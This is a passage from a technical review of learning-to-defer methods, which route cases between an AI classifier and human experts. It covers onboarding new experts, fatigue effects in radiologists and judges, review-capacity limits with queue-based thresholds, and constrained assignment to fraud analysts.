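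These experts were also simulated, each perfect on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and always wrong on the other two. When Ramgolam and colleagues made them perfect on only two categories, the tailored systems scored 0.9 and 3.6 points below the classifier working alone, and the average-expert system 11.8 points below it. The ideal rule can never do worse than the classifier, because it can leave every case to the classifier, so these losses come from misjudging the experts. The method also requires people to be consistently right or consistently wrong on similar images. A radiologist who is right on 85 of 100 scans that look alike does not meet that requirement. The paper also warns that noise in the few initial answers can do disproportionate damage.

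*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) selects experts without training a deferral rule. It uses conformal prediction, which replaces the classifier's single answer with a set of candidates built to include the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. An ambiguous scan might produce the set "benign or cancer". The method then selects the expert best able to tell those candidates apart, using a score called segregativity that is calculated from a small assessment set for each person. A newcomer joins by completing the assessment. On two datasets with several experts each, and with three classifier designs, the method was competitive with or better than trained deferral rules. When data were scarce, it needed up to 91.3% fewer expert answers to match them.

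However, the method uses the classifier's uncertainty to determine whether to pass a case on, and uses the experts' records only to choose which expert receives it. Like a confidence threshold, it can therefore pass cases to people who are worse at those cases than the AI.

### What a warm-up can miss

All these methods assume that the context set resembles the newcomer's real work. It did in Tailor's experiments, because the context sets came from the same pool of images as the test cases. A breast-screening programme would find this harder to arrange. Almost all screening mammograms are normal, so 50 random ones would contain only one or two abnormal scans, which is almost no evidence of how well the newcomer finds cancer. The programme could add abnormal scans, but the warm-up would then have a very different case mix from her daily work, and she may read old scans differently when no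 patient is waiting for the result. Under a deferral rule, her daily work consists of the scans the AI passes to her, so the warm-up should contain the same kinds of scans.

Even a well-chosen context set is small. If a new expert is right on 85% of the relevant scans, an estimate from 50 answers has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is barely enough to distinguish 85% from 75%. The trained encoder makes the estimate more precise by using what it learned from other experts. This helps only if the new expert resembles them, and the fewer answers she gives, the more the system depends on that resemblance.

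The answers also have to be recent. Tailor and colleagues say so, but the plain encoder averages the entries regardless of order, and the counts behind the identity-free profile ignore dates too. Suppose she got 92% of 25 scans right a year ago and 72% of 25 last week. The profile would put her at about 82%, which matches her accuracy at neither time. Dropping the older half would bring the estimate closer to her present accuracy but raise its standard error to 9 points. A new warm-up before each shift would keep the answers recent, but it would require 50 readings a day and measure her accuracy only at the start of the shift. Like Tailor and colleagues, *No Need for Learning to Defer?* leaves experts who change over time to future work.

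### When there is no context set at all

Some newcomers will start work without a warm-up. A system that relies on fine-tuning can keep treating them as the average expert. The set encoder is less predictable, as Tailor and colleagues acknowledge. They tested it on CIFAR-10 by replacing the expert's profile with zeros. Coverage rose to nearly 99%, so the system deferred about one case in 100 to the expert. They call this appropriate, arguing that not deferring is the safe choice when the system has no information about the expert.

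When nothing is known about a newcomer, letting the AI keep every case is safe only where the average newcomer is no better than the AI. In the invented department from the previous section, the AI is right on 99% of easy scans, 85% of medium ones and 60% of hard ones. Suppose that locums average 97%, 90% and 78%, and that nobody knows anything about tonight's locum in particular. The average rule would still give her the medium and hard scans, and the department would be right on 93.6% of all scans. If the AI kept everything, the department would be right on 89.65%, making 395 more errors in 10,000 scans.

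It is unclear which situation the experiment represents. The appendix gives p = 0.95 and describes this as the most diverse setting, but in the main text 0.95 makes the experts nearly identical and 0.1 makes them most diverse. If p was 0.1, the average expert was right on about 27% of images, and the AI should have kept nearly all of them. If p was 0.95, every expert was right on at least 95% of the images in every category, and withholding the cases from them was safe only if the classifier was about as good.

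This caution is an unplanned by-product of training. Context sets were always present in training, so the system was never taught how to respond to a row of zeros, and another dataset could produce a different response. For people without a context set, Tailor and colleagues suggest a more dependable option, which is to use a second system trained on the average expert.

According to Papernotes, the identity-free method can also use a newcomer's own estimate of her accuracy as the prior. If she claims 90% and the department counts the claim as ten answers, the estimate starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.77 after she gets 14 of her first 20 cases right. An inflated claim therefore loses influence, but only as her answers come in. If she answers one case in 100, collecting 20 answers from live work would take about 2,000 cases.

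## Fatigue and accuracy that changes during a working day

A warm-up set given at eight in the morning measures how accurately a newcomer reads at that hour. Her accuracy may be different by four in the afternoon, and so may that of a colleague whose answers the department has been collecting for years. A deferral rule with one q(x) per person uses an average over all the hours in the training data, so it can send someone too few cases when they are at their best and too many when they are not.

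### How much accuracy changes in a day

Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations*, analysed test readings by 197 radiologists at mammography workshops. Specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that a reader correctly clears, was 82.74% between 8 and 10 in the morning and 71.70% between 10 and noon. It was back above 81% in the early afternoon and fell again after four. The readers' ability to find cancers did not change detectably. A lunch break might explain the recovery, but so might differences between the radiologists who read at different hours, because each was assessed only once. The study adjusted for experience and fellowship training. A third of the test cases were malignant, far more than in screening, and the readings did not affect any patient's care.

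Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) analysed 117,402 reports from real work that radiology residents drafted and senior staff then corrected. They scored how similar each draft was to the final version, where 1 means the senior changed nothing. On Fridays the average fell from 0.85 at 8 am to 0.69 at 5 pm, and on day shifts it rose for a while after lunch. Mou and colleagues, who reuse these curves, point out that similarity is not the same as accuracy. Senior staff also correct wording, and they may edit differently late in the day.

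Mou and colleagues also examined the records of 2,571 crowdworkers who had each labelled 200 CIFAR-10 images in a row. Eighteen workers' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first hundred images and the second, and nine of the eighteen had passed the dataset's attention checks. One worker's accuracy was almost perfect for about 120 images and then collapsed. Another's dropped to about 15% for about twenty images and then recovered. Other people stayed accurate on the same images, so the images did not cause the drops. But the eighteen were 0.7% of the workers, and some of them may have been bored rather than tired.

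By far the largest study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found no decline in accuracy. It followed 360 readers through the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme. Psychologists have expected a "vigilance decrement" in such work since the 1940s, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The mammogram readers found the same share of cancers throughout sessions of up to 200 cases. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. The average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

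For normal mammograms, q(x) rose as the session went on. A deferral rule that assumed a steady decline would have taken cases away from these readers when they were making the fewest mistakes.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers became less willing to recall a woman rather than better at telling cancers from normal tissue. Such a shift can also lead readers to miss more cancers. In an earlier Norwegian study that they discuss, false recalls fell by 10 per 1,000 women over the first hundred cases, but detected cancers also fell, by 0.2 per 1,000. Those readers improved under the 0-1 loss but got worse under any loss that counts a missed cancer as worse than 50 false recalls.

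The English readers could also take breaks when they liked. If a reader stopped because she felt tired, there was no record of how she would have read the next scan. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis on sessions of at least a given length and saw the same trend, which rules out the explanation that readers with high recall rates left early. The repeated analysis doesn't show what would happen if software kept sending scans to someone who would rather have stopped.

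### What else an order effect can mean

The best-known evidence on fatigue in experts comes from parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, whose day was divided into three sessions by two meal breaks. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who have made many decisions fall back on the easier option, which is to refuse.

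Critics proposed two explanations other than tiredness, one of which was the order of cases. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people who took part in the hearings and learned that prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually came last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline in favorable rulings remained after they controlled for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

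Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never tires but avoids starting a long case just before a break. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. With five minutes left before a break, 12% of the cases heading for a favourable ruling would still fit, compared with 46% of the others. Since 36% of all rulings were favourable, about 13% of the cases the judge starts at that point would end favourably. The postponed cases open the next session and raise the favourable share of its first rulings above 36%. Although the judge treated every case alike, the simulated curve had much the same shape as the real one.

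In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed newly collected rulings from 2005 to 2008 by the same parole boards and found a similar but weaker pattern. It held with and without lawyers, and when they tested several of Glöckner's predictions, they found little sign that session planning was the main cause. Two of the four researchers had worked on the 2011 study. Order probably has some effect in these courts, but a fall from 65% to nearly zero is too large to take as a measure of fatigue. Parole rulings have no correct answer on record, so the data can show that decisions changed but not that errors increased.

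The same problem arises with a radiologist's records. Her accuracy will appear to rise towards the end of each session if she puts off long, difficult scans until after her break, whereas it will appear to fall if she clears the easy ones first. In *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024) found that 26 radiologists gave more suspicious scores later in the day across 35,004 readings. The rise was only about 0.05 on a five-point scale over ten hours, possibly because afternoon patients differed from morning ones.

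In half of the original trial by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, two experts read the same batch of mammograms in opposite orders. The recall rate fell with time for both, so the women's characteristics could not have produced the trend. Without such a check, a deferral rule trained on time of day may learn patterns in how appointments were scheduled.

### Tired by the clock or tired by the cases

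A radiologist's fatigue can depend on the time of day or on her caseload. Fatigue from the time of day is one of the outside changes described earlier, and her accuracy at time t is then q_t(x), however many scans she has read. The deferral rule helps cause fatigue from caseload, because passing her a scan now changes how well she reads the next one. In that case her accuracy is q(x, w), where w is the number of cases she has handled since her last rest.

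A clock-driven expert needs a simple amendment to the usual rule, which is to defer when q_t(x) ≥ c(x). Each case is still a separate decision. For a workload-driven expert, let V(w) be the number of correct answers the department can expect on the remaining cases if she has handled w so far. Deferring the current case gains q(x, w) − c(x) now and changes the prospects for the rest from V(w) to V(w + 1). The best rule is therefore to defer when

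q(x, w) − c(x) ≥ V(w) − V(w + 1)

The right-hand side is how much using her now worsens her later readings. It is positive if work tires her. It can be negative early in a shift if she needs a few scans to warm up, and then it is worth sending her some that the AI would read slightly better.

In the invented department from earlier, the AI is right on 85% of medium scans and 60% of hard ones. A radiologist is right on 92% of medium scans and 80% of hard ones when she is fresh, and on 82% and 70% when she is tired. Suppose 40 medium scans arrive in the morning and 40 hard ones in the afternoon, and she tires after her fortieth scan of the day.

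| Plan | Medium scans, morning | Hard scans, afternoon | Correct out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the better party on the current scan | Radiologist, 36.8 right | Tired radiologist, 28 right | 64.8 |
| Save her for the hard scans | AI, 34 right | Fresh radiologist, 32 right | 66 |

Each medium scan she reads adds an average of 0.07 correct answers in the morning but loses 0.10 in the afternoon, so the AI should read all the medium scans. If only 25 hard scans were due, she could read 15 medium ones first without losing any correct answers in the afternoon. Deciding who should read a morning scan therefore requires a forecast of how many hard scans the afternoon will bring.

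Now suppose she tires at noon no matter how much she has worked. Saving her for the hard scans doesn't help, because she is still tired when they reach her. The second plan would yield 34 + 28 = 62 correct answers, 2.8 fewer than the first. Under the first plan, though, the department's records would show the same accuracy in both situations, 92% in the morning and 70% in the afternoon.

Most of the published evidence has the same ambiguity. *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*, a report by AuntMinnie, describes 32 radiology fellows who made clinically important errors on 2% of body scans by day and 3% at night. In *Increased error rates in preliminary reports issued by radiology residents*, the odds of a major error nearly doubled in the last two hours of 12-hour overnight shifts, but the researchers could not say whether fatigue or a disturbed body clock was responsible. Danziger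 and colleagues included both the number of cases and the minutes since the break in one model. Only the number of cases predicted the rulings, which suggests workload was responsible, but the two measures were so closely correlated (0.72) that the researchers call this only a hint. A department could separate the effects of workload and time by randomly varying how many scans it sends the same person before a given hour.

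### Learning the shape of a session

Mou and colleagues' method, expert-drift-adapted learning to defer (EDA-L2D), uses the first rule but replaces q(x) with q_t(x), where t is a case's position in a sequence, such as 30 for the thirtieth image of a session. They built two versions.

The simpler one gives the network a separate "defer" output for every position, so a session of 50 images needs 50 of them. All positions share the outputs for the K answers. At the thirtieth image, the network compares those outputs with the thirtieth "defer" output, which it learned from expert answers at that position. A fifty-first image has no "defer" output of its own, so the network has to reuse the fiftieth.

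The other version uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary from each case to the next. For each case, the network takes in the image and a record of whether the expert's last answer was right, updates the summary, and uses it to compute the "defer" output. During training, the network receives this feedback after every case. In use, feedback exists only for cases that went to the expert, so after other cases the network keeps the last result it has. If it rarely defers, it can miss a recovery in the expert's accuracy.

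The three annotators in the simulations mentioned earlier were among the eighteen crowdworkers whose accuracy fell. Each session had 50 steps. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

| Annotator | One rule for the session | One "defer" output per step | Recurrent | Recurrent, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapses late in the session | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Lapses briefly and recovers | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
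| Improves, then declines late | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Nearly all the gain comes from knowing in advance how the expert's accuracy changes during a session. Feedback on the expert's answers adds at most 0.36 points, and less than 0.05 for two of the three annotators. If a person tires at the same point in every session, their position in the session already provides most of the information about their current accuracy.

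The researchers then replaced the simulated answers with these three people's real ones. The recurrent version beat the single rule by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, close to the simulated gains, though the last figure is too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers per person. This supports one simplification in the simulator, which ignores which images a person finds hard. It is weaker evidence about future sessions, because the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers. The researchers did not check whether the annotator whose accuracy collapsed after 120 images would show the same drop the next day.

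When the expert's accuracy departs from the learned curve, feedback helps more but still not much. In one test, accuracy dropped by an extra 15 points for five steps at an unexpected moment. During the drop, feedback added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three annotators. For the one with the brief lapse, the recurrent version's lead over the single rule shrank from 2.15 points to 0.74. Five right-or-wrong results are too few to distinguish someone who is right 80% of the time from someone who is right 95% of the time. For the annotator whose accuracy collapsed, late feedback was also worse than wrong feedback. Delivering results only every ten steps cut the benefit from 0.36 points to 0.15, while reversing 30% of them at random cut it to 0.27.

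Mou and colleagues also ran a test on chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy changed over a working week. They measured performance by the AUROC, the chance that the system gives a higher score to an X-ray with a given finding than to one without it. Averaged over 14 findings, the AUROC was 0.792 with a single rule, 0.837 with one "defer" output per step, and 0.836 with the recurrent version. When the radiologist's accuracy followed a curve from the emergency department, the AUROC rose from 0.774 to 0.807. Every method had a separate model for each weekday, so these gains come from tracking changes within the day.

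The size of the drift was artificial, however. Mou and colleagues took its shape from the residents' report similarities and its range, 69.5% to 88.5%, from the accuracy of individual radiologists on different diseases. Changes within that range were too small to alter the deferral decisions, so the researchers doubled the differences between weekdays and multiplied those within a day by six (three for the emergency department), keeping accuracy between 50% and 100%. They call this a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform. The experiment shows that the method can follow an expert whose accuracy varies widely, but the need for amplification suggests that the single rule would have done almost as well if the changes had been of a more ordinary size.

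These curves also don't account for a deferral system reducing the annotator's workload. The annotator whose accuracy collapsed had labelled about 120 images himself by then. In the simulation, his accuracy collapses at the same point even if the AI has handled half of the images. If the labelling wore him out, a system that took over some of the work would have postponed the collapse, and a rule fitted to the old curve would stop sending him images too early.

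### Counting the cases a person has handled

In FALCON, the method that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, propose, the expert tires only by working. The system keeps a count w, which goes up by one whenever it defers a case and stays the same when the AI decides. The expert's accuracy follows a curve with two parts:

- up to case w₁: start + (peak − start) · (w / w₁)²
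- after case w₁: floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(k · (w − w₂)))

The first part is a warm-up, and the second is a decline that is halfway to the floor at case w₂ and steeper when k is larger. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, the expert's probability of being correct starts at 90%, is almost 100% by the tenth case, and falls to 85% at the 75th and about 72% at the 100th. At any given point in the session, the probability is the same for easy and hard images.

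Each deferral changes w, so the system has to plan over a whole session. Zhang and colleagues train it to do this by reinforcement learning. The program works through many simulated sessions, receives one point for every correct final answer, and shifts towards choices that led to higher totals. In principle, it learns the future points lost by deferring, V(w) − V(w + 1), without anyone calculating them.

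Training must also keep to a budget for the expert's time. For a coverage of about 40%, the program must defer between 55% and 65% of cases. A penalty on deferring grows while the program is above the upper limit and shrinks when it falls back below. A second penalty enforces the lower limit in the same way. This is the "constrained optimisation" of the title. The budget covers one person's session and leaves out queues and staffing.

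Every simulated session has a new fatigue curve with randomly chosen settings. In use, the system receives the image and the count but no feedback on whether the expert was right. It therefore follows a policy that worked well across many curves instead of fitting a curve to the individual.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, FA-L2D, from four image collections: everyday objects (CIFAR-100), colon tissue, mouse bone, and photographs labelled by emotion. They used it to compare their method with four that assume the expert's accuracy is constant, including those of Mozannar and Sontag and of Tailor and colleagues. The score, out of 100, is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which is roughly the average accuracy over all possible divisions of the work. The last three rows of the table show zero-shot tests, in which the systems were tested on fatigue patterns without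 further training for them.

| Test | FALCON | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Photographs by emotion | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Mouse bone | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, little fatigue, zero-shot | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-100, normal fatigue, zero-shot | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| CIFAR-100, rapid fatigue, zero-shot | 71.7 | 67.5 |

FALCON's lead is one to three points on the main tests and two to five on the zero-shot ones. Training it on the exact fatigue pattern used in the test raised its score by only 0.7 points for both normal and rapid fatigue, so not knowing the individual's fatigue curve made little difference. In the rapid pattern, the expert's accuracy falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps.

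Some of this lead could come from tracking fatigue rather than from planning ahead. To check this, Zhang and colleagues gave an ordinary deferral system the same kind of memory network and an estimate of the workload, but still trained it one case at a time. These additions helped when the AI kept most of the cases and made the system worse when the expert received most of them. FALCON did better at every coverage. We would expect this from the worked example above, since planning matters most when the expert does enough work to tire. Neither paper compares FALCON with EDA-L2D.

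The benchmark's experts tire far more than most of the people in the studies above. Their accuracy declines towards a floor between 40% and 50% on CIFAR-100, and between 60% and 70% on colon tissue. Zhang and colleagues note that when fatigue was slight, dividing the work between the expert and the AI no longer clearly beat giving all of it to one of them. This is partly because the simulated expert has no particular strengths, so the system cannot gain by matching images to her skills.

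For a more realistic curve, they used a 1997 study of mammogram reading by Cowley and Gale, in which radiologists' correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. They applied this curve to a simulated expert on the colon-tissue images, and FALCON again performed best. But the 1997 study's title, *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance*, suggests that the hour may have mattered, whereas the simulated decline depends only on the number of films read. If the hour was responsible, sending the expert fewer cases would not have prevented the decline. In the English screening data, sensitivity did not fall over 200 cases, so a decline of that size seems doubtful for experienced readers who choose their own breaks.

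Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a difficult case probably tires people more than an easy one, but FALCON counts each as one case. A system that sends people mainly hard cases would underestimate how tired they are. The count also never goes down within a session, although residents' reports improved after lunch. Unless someone resets it at the break, the system will treat a rested radiologist as if she had been reading nonstop since morning.

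## Limits on how many cases people can review

The rule "defer when q(x) ≥ c(x)" doesn't limit how many cases it sends to people. If a radiologist is slightly better than the AI on every case, the rule sends her all of them. Leitão and colleagues argued in 2022 that research on learning to defer had not addressed fundamental problems of deployment, and limited reviewing time is one of them.

### A price for each review

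Capacity is the number of cases that the people on duty can review in a given period. Deferring case x raises the expected number of correct answers by q(x) − c(x). When there is not enough time for every case with a positive gain, the best rule ranks the cases by this difference, as Raghu and colleagues did, and defers from the top until the capacity is used up. If λ is the gain from the last case that fits, the rule becomes

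defer when q(x) − c(x) ≥ λ

If several cases tie at λ, the department defers only as many as reviewers have time for. λ is the minimum gain that justifies a review, because reviewing one case displaces another whose review would gain about λ. When reviewers have time to spare, λ is 0 and the old rule applies again. Engineers choose the fixed penalty from the first section once, whereas λ changes whenever the staff or the incoming cases do. If some cases take longer than others, the department should divide each case's gain by the minutes its review takes and set a minimum gain per minute.

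Suppose the invented department receives 1,000 scans a day: 600 easy, 250 medium and 150 hard. As before, the AI is right on 99%, 85% and 60% of them, respectively, and the radiologists on 97%, 92% and 80%. Four radiologists, reading 100 scans each, can read all the medium and hard ones with no time to spare. Then two of them fall ill for five days. With a fixed threshold of 0, the system keeps sending 400 scans a day to the remaining two, who can read only 200, so 1,000 scans are waiting by the fifth evening. When the other two return, the team can read 400 scans a day but still receives 400, so the backlog stays at 1,000.

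If the department raises the threshold to 0.07 during the absence, the remaining radiologists read all the hard scans and 50 of the medium ones. The department gets 930 scans a day right instead of 944, and no scan waits. If the department keeps the threshold fixed, a backlog grows, and to clear it the department must leave all medium scans to the AI for four days after the two radiologists return. Under either plan, the AI reads 1,000 medium scans that a radiologist would otherwise have read, and the department gets 70 fewer scans right. Keeping the threshold fixed also adds a total of 4,500 days of waiting across all patients.

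The department could instead let the AI's answer stand whenever no radiologist reaches a scan by evening. But if the radiologists read scans in order of arrival, they would spend 125 of their 200 readings on medium scans and leave half of the hard ones to the AI. The department would then get about 920 scans a day right, ten fewer than with the higher threshold.

A shortage of reviewers also affects which expert changes matter. If the radiologists' accuracy fell by five points on both medium and hard scans, the ranking would stay the same, and the two still at work should read the same 200 scans. If their accuracy fell from 80% to 65% on hard scans only, they would still beat the AI on those scans, but by only five points. The medium scans, where they beat it by seven, should then come first. So when capacity is limited, an outdated estimate can cause an avoidable loss even if the change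 doesn't affect whether the expert or the AI is more accurate on any case.

### A threshold that follows the queue

A hospital that knows who is ill can work out λ each morning. On a large online platform, the numbers of posts and reviewers change too quickly for that. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which is four million posts per reviewer. Their model divides time into short periods, with these steps in each:

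1. A new post may arrive. The AI can see its type, which stands for features such as a sensitive word, but not how harmful this particular post is.
2. The AI immediately keeps or removes the post, depending on whether posts of that type are harmful on average.
3. The AI decides whether the post also joins a queue for human review.
4. The software picks one post from the queue. The chance that its review finishes in this period depends on how many reviewers are working and how long that type takes.
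5. On finishing, the reviewer sees the true harm and reverses the AI's decision if it was wrong.

Delay is harmful because the AI's decision stands while a post waits for review. If the decision is wrong, a harmful post stays visible or a harmless one stays hidden until a reviewer corrects the mistake or the post's lifetime ends, after which nobody views it.

Let u_k be the expected loss per period from the AI's decision on a post of type k, and ℓ_k the lifetime of such posts. The average total loss is u_k · ℓ_k for an unreviewed post, but only u_k · d for a post reviewed after d periods. Suppose harm is +1 for a bad post and −1 for a good one. If half of all text posts are bad, u is 0.5 whether the AI keeps or removes them. If 95% of videos are bad, the AI removes them all and u is 0.05.

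Platforms commonly send a post to review if its expected harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that this ignores how much harm varies among posts of the same type. If 10% of a type's posts have a harm of 10 and the rest have a harm of −2, the average is −0.8, so the AI keeps them. But u is 1, twice its value for the text posts whose average harm is exactly zero.

Their algorithm, BACID (short for "balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay"), has two rules:

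- **Admission:** a post of type k joins the queue if β · u_k · ℓ_k ≥ Q_k, where Q_k is the number of posts of that type already waiting.
- **Scheduling:** reviewers turn to the type with the largest μ_k · Q_k, where μ_k is the speed at which one reviewer handles that type, and take its oldest post.

BACID uses the length of the queue in place of the price λ. The paper sets β to 1/√(K · ℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime. With two types that both live for 500 periods, β is about 0.032. A text post from the example then joins the queue if at most seven other text posts are waiting, and a video joins only if no other video is waiting. If half the reviewers leave, the queues take longer to empty and fewer posts join them, so BACID adjusts without a staff roster or a forecast.

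Lykouris and Weng measure regret as the average extra loss per period compared with an idealised plan. The plan knows all arrivals and shifts in advance and reviews its chosen posts without delay, but it cannot exceed the reviewers' total capacity within each window of w periods. Apart from constant factors, BACID's regret is at most

w · √(K · ℓ_max) + K

A larger β admits more posts, which reduces the loss from unreviewed posts but lengthens the queues. The bound on the loss from unreviewed posts contains w/β, and the bound on the loss from queueing contains K · β · ℓ_max. With the chosen β, both grow with the square root of the lifetime.

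Fixed policies can do much worse than BACID. Suppose one post arrives every period and a review takes two periods on average. If the AI decides everything, no mistakes are corrected. If every post joins the queue, the queue grows until posts expire before anyone reads them. Both policies have regret proportional to the posts' lifetime, so making lifetimes 100 times longer multiplies their regret by 100 but BACID's bound by only 10. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic stationary policy can beat square-root growth in every setting. The bound describes how losses scale and is too loose to predict their size on a real platform. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) also derives threshold policies, but from a different model of an imperfect algorithm and congested experts.

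In one simulation, nine reviewers worked for 4,000 periods and two for the next 1,000, and this cycle repeated for 500,000 periods. BACID's regret stayed close to zero. Five policies that didn't take the queue into account did far worse, including one that was given the arrival rates and staffing and adjusted its admissions to them. That policy admits, on average, as many posts as the reviewers can handle, so a chance surge creates a queue that it does nothing to shorten.

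### A separate queue for informative posts

To use BACID, a platform needs to know how harmful each type of post tends to be. It has to learn this from reviews, and posts that skip the queue provide no labels. A common solution is optimism, which gives each type the highest value of u_k that is still plausible given the data so far. Types with few reviews then look valuable and should get more reviews.

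Lykouris and Weng show how this can fail. In their example, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the platform does not yet know the rate for videos. Videos have much shorter lifetimes, so even an optimistic estimate lets few of them wait for review. The text queue is always longer, so the reviewers always choose it. With no reviewed videos to learn from, the AI estimates their average harm at zero and keeps them all.

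The learning version, OLBACID, adds a second queue that holds one post. If this queue is empty, a post enters it when the reviews so far leave real doubt about whether its type is harmful on average. Reviewers always take this post first. The number of posts that enter the second queue grows only with the logarithm of the running time, so it uses little of the reviewers' capacity in the long run. A further version pools types that take similar time to review and learns from features they share, which keeps the regret bound from growing with the number of types.

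In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the optimistic version reviewed no videos, whereas OLBACID learned early that most were harmful. When videos had lifetimes almost as long as those of text posts, the optimistic version reviewed them too, and OLBACID's advantage disappeared.

All these results assume that a reviewer sees the true harm of every post. The model therefore accounts for limited review capacity but not human error. A tired or inexperienced reviewer can slow the queue but never gives a wrong answer. In this report's notation, q(x) = 1 for every case, so the gain from a review is 1 − c(x), which depends only on how unsure the AI is. The resulting rule is again a confidence threshold, but the threshold depends on the queue and the harm at stake.

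Suppose the AI is right on 55% of sarcastic posts and real reviewers on 60%, while on suspected spam the AI is right 80% of the time and reviewers 95%. A system built for perfect reviewers predicts 45 extra correct answers from 100 reviews of sarcastic posts and 20 from 100 reviews of spam. The actual gains are 5 and 15, so the system prioritizes sarcastic posts when reviewing spam would help more. Reviewers' mistakes would also enter the data OLBACID learns from. Lykouris and Weng list reviewers of differing, imperfect skill as the first open question.

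### Assigning cases to people with individual limits

Fraud analysts make mistakes, and each can handle only so many alerts in a shift. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) account for both in DeCCaF, a method presented in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. A classifier estimates the chance that a case is fraud, and a second model estimates the chance that a given analyst would judge the case correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases, such as one day's alerts, to maximize the total chance of correct decisions. Each case goes to exactly one analyst or to the classifier, and no analyst exceeds their limit.

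Assigning a batch of cases together, rather than one at a time, can change who gets which case. Suppose Ana and Ben have time for one case each. Ana would be right on case A with probability 0.95 and on case B with probability 0.90, and Ben with probabilities 0.90 and 0.60. If case A arrives first and goes to the better analyst, Ana gets A and Ben gets B, for an expected 1.55 correct answers. Giving A to Ben and B to Ana raises this to 1.80. Subtracting a fixed penalty from each analyst's probabilities and giving each case to the analyst with the higher score produces the same assignment, provided Ana's penalty is between 0.05 and 0.30 higher than Ben's.

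The second model covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it can learn from records where only one analyst judged each case. In training, both models give more weight to cases where a mistake costs more.

Alves and colleagues tested the method on a public set of one million artificial bank-account applications modelled on real ones, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. A separate model raised alerts, which were divided among nine simulated analysts and the classifier. Each analyst's chances of missing a fraud and of raising a false alarm depended on the details of the application and on the alert model's score. These analysts are more realistic than simulated experts who know some categories perfectly and guess on the rest, but the researchers still chose the formula for their errors. The training data contained about 2,900 past decisions per analyst.

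The six scenarios combined two alert rates with three costs for a false alarm. Each had 25 variations, which differed in the training records and in the analysts' limits. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counted as 1. The one-vs-all method, a version of Verma and Nalisnick's approach for several experts, sends each alert to the analyst with the highest estimate, or to the next highest if that analyst has reached their limit.

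| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

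DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every scenario, and Alves and colleagues put the average reduction at 8.4%. But in the first scenario it beat random assignment in only 56% of the variations, a result that could be due to chance. In the two scenarios with the lowest cost for false alarms, the model of the analysts did worse than chance at predicting which alerts a given analyst would get right. DeCCaF's largest gain over the one-vs-all method, about 15%, came in one of these two scenarios. That gain may come mostly from choosing which alerts to leave to the classifier, as Alves and colleagues suggest is possible, rather than from matching alerts to analysts.

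Only the solver uses the limits, so staffing changes don't require retraining. If Ana is ill, her limit becomes 0 and the solver divides her cases among the others. Some may go to the classifier, which can handle them because Alves and colleagues trained it on all kinds of alerts rather than using joint training.

New analysts are harder to accommodate. The model identifies people by an index, so it has no data on someone with no past decisions. If an existing analyst gets better or worse, the solver keeps using the old estimates. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. This would supply data for retraining and allow fair comparisons between colleagues, since a system that sends the hardest cases to the best analyst can make that person's record look poor.

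### Sharing the work evenly

*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) sets the limits during training instead. Engineers specify a minimum and maximum share of cases for each expert and for the classifier. In each round, the program estimates who should handle each training case, adjusts those estimates as little as possible to satisfy the limits, and trains the deferral rule on the result. The adjustment again uses weights that make an overused expert less likely to be chosen and an underused one more likely.

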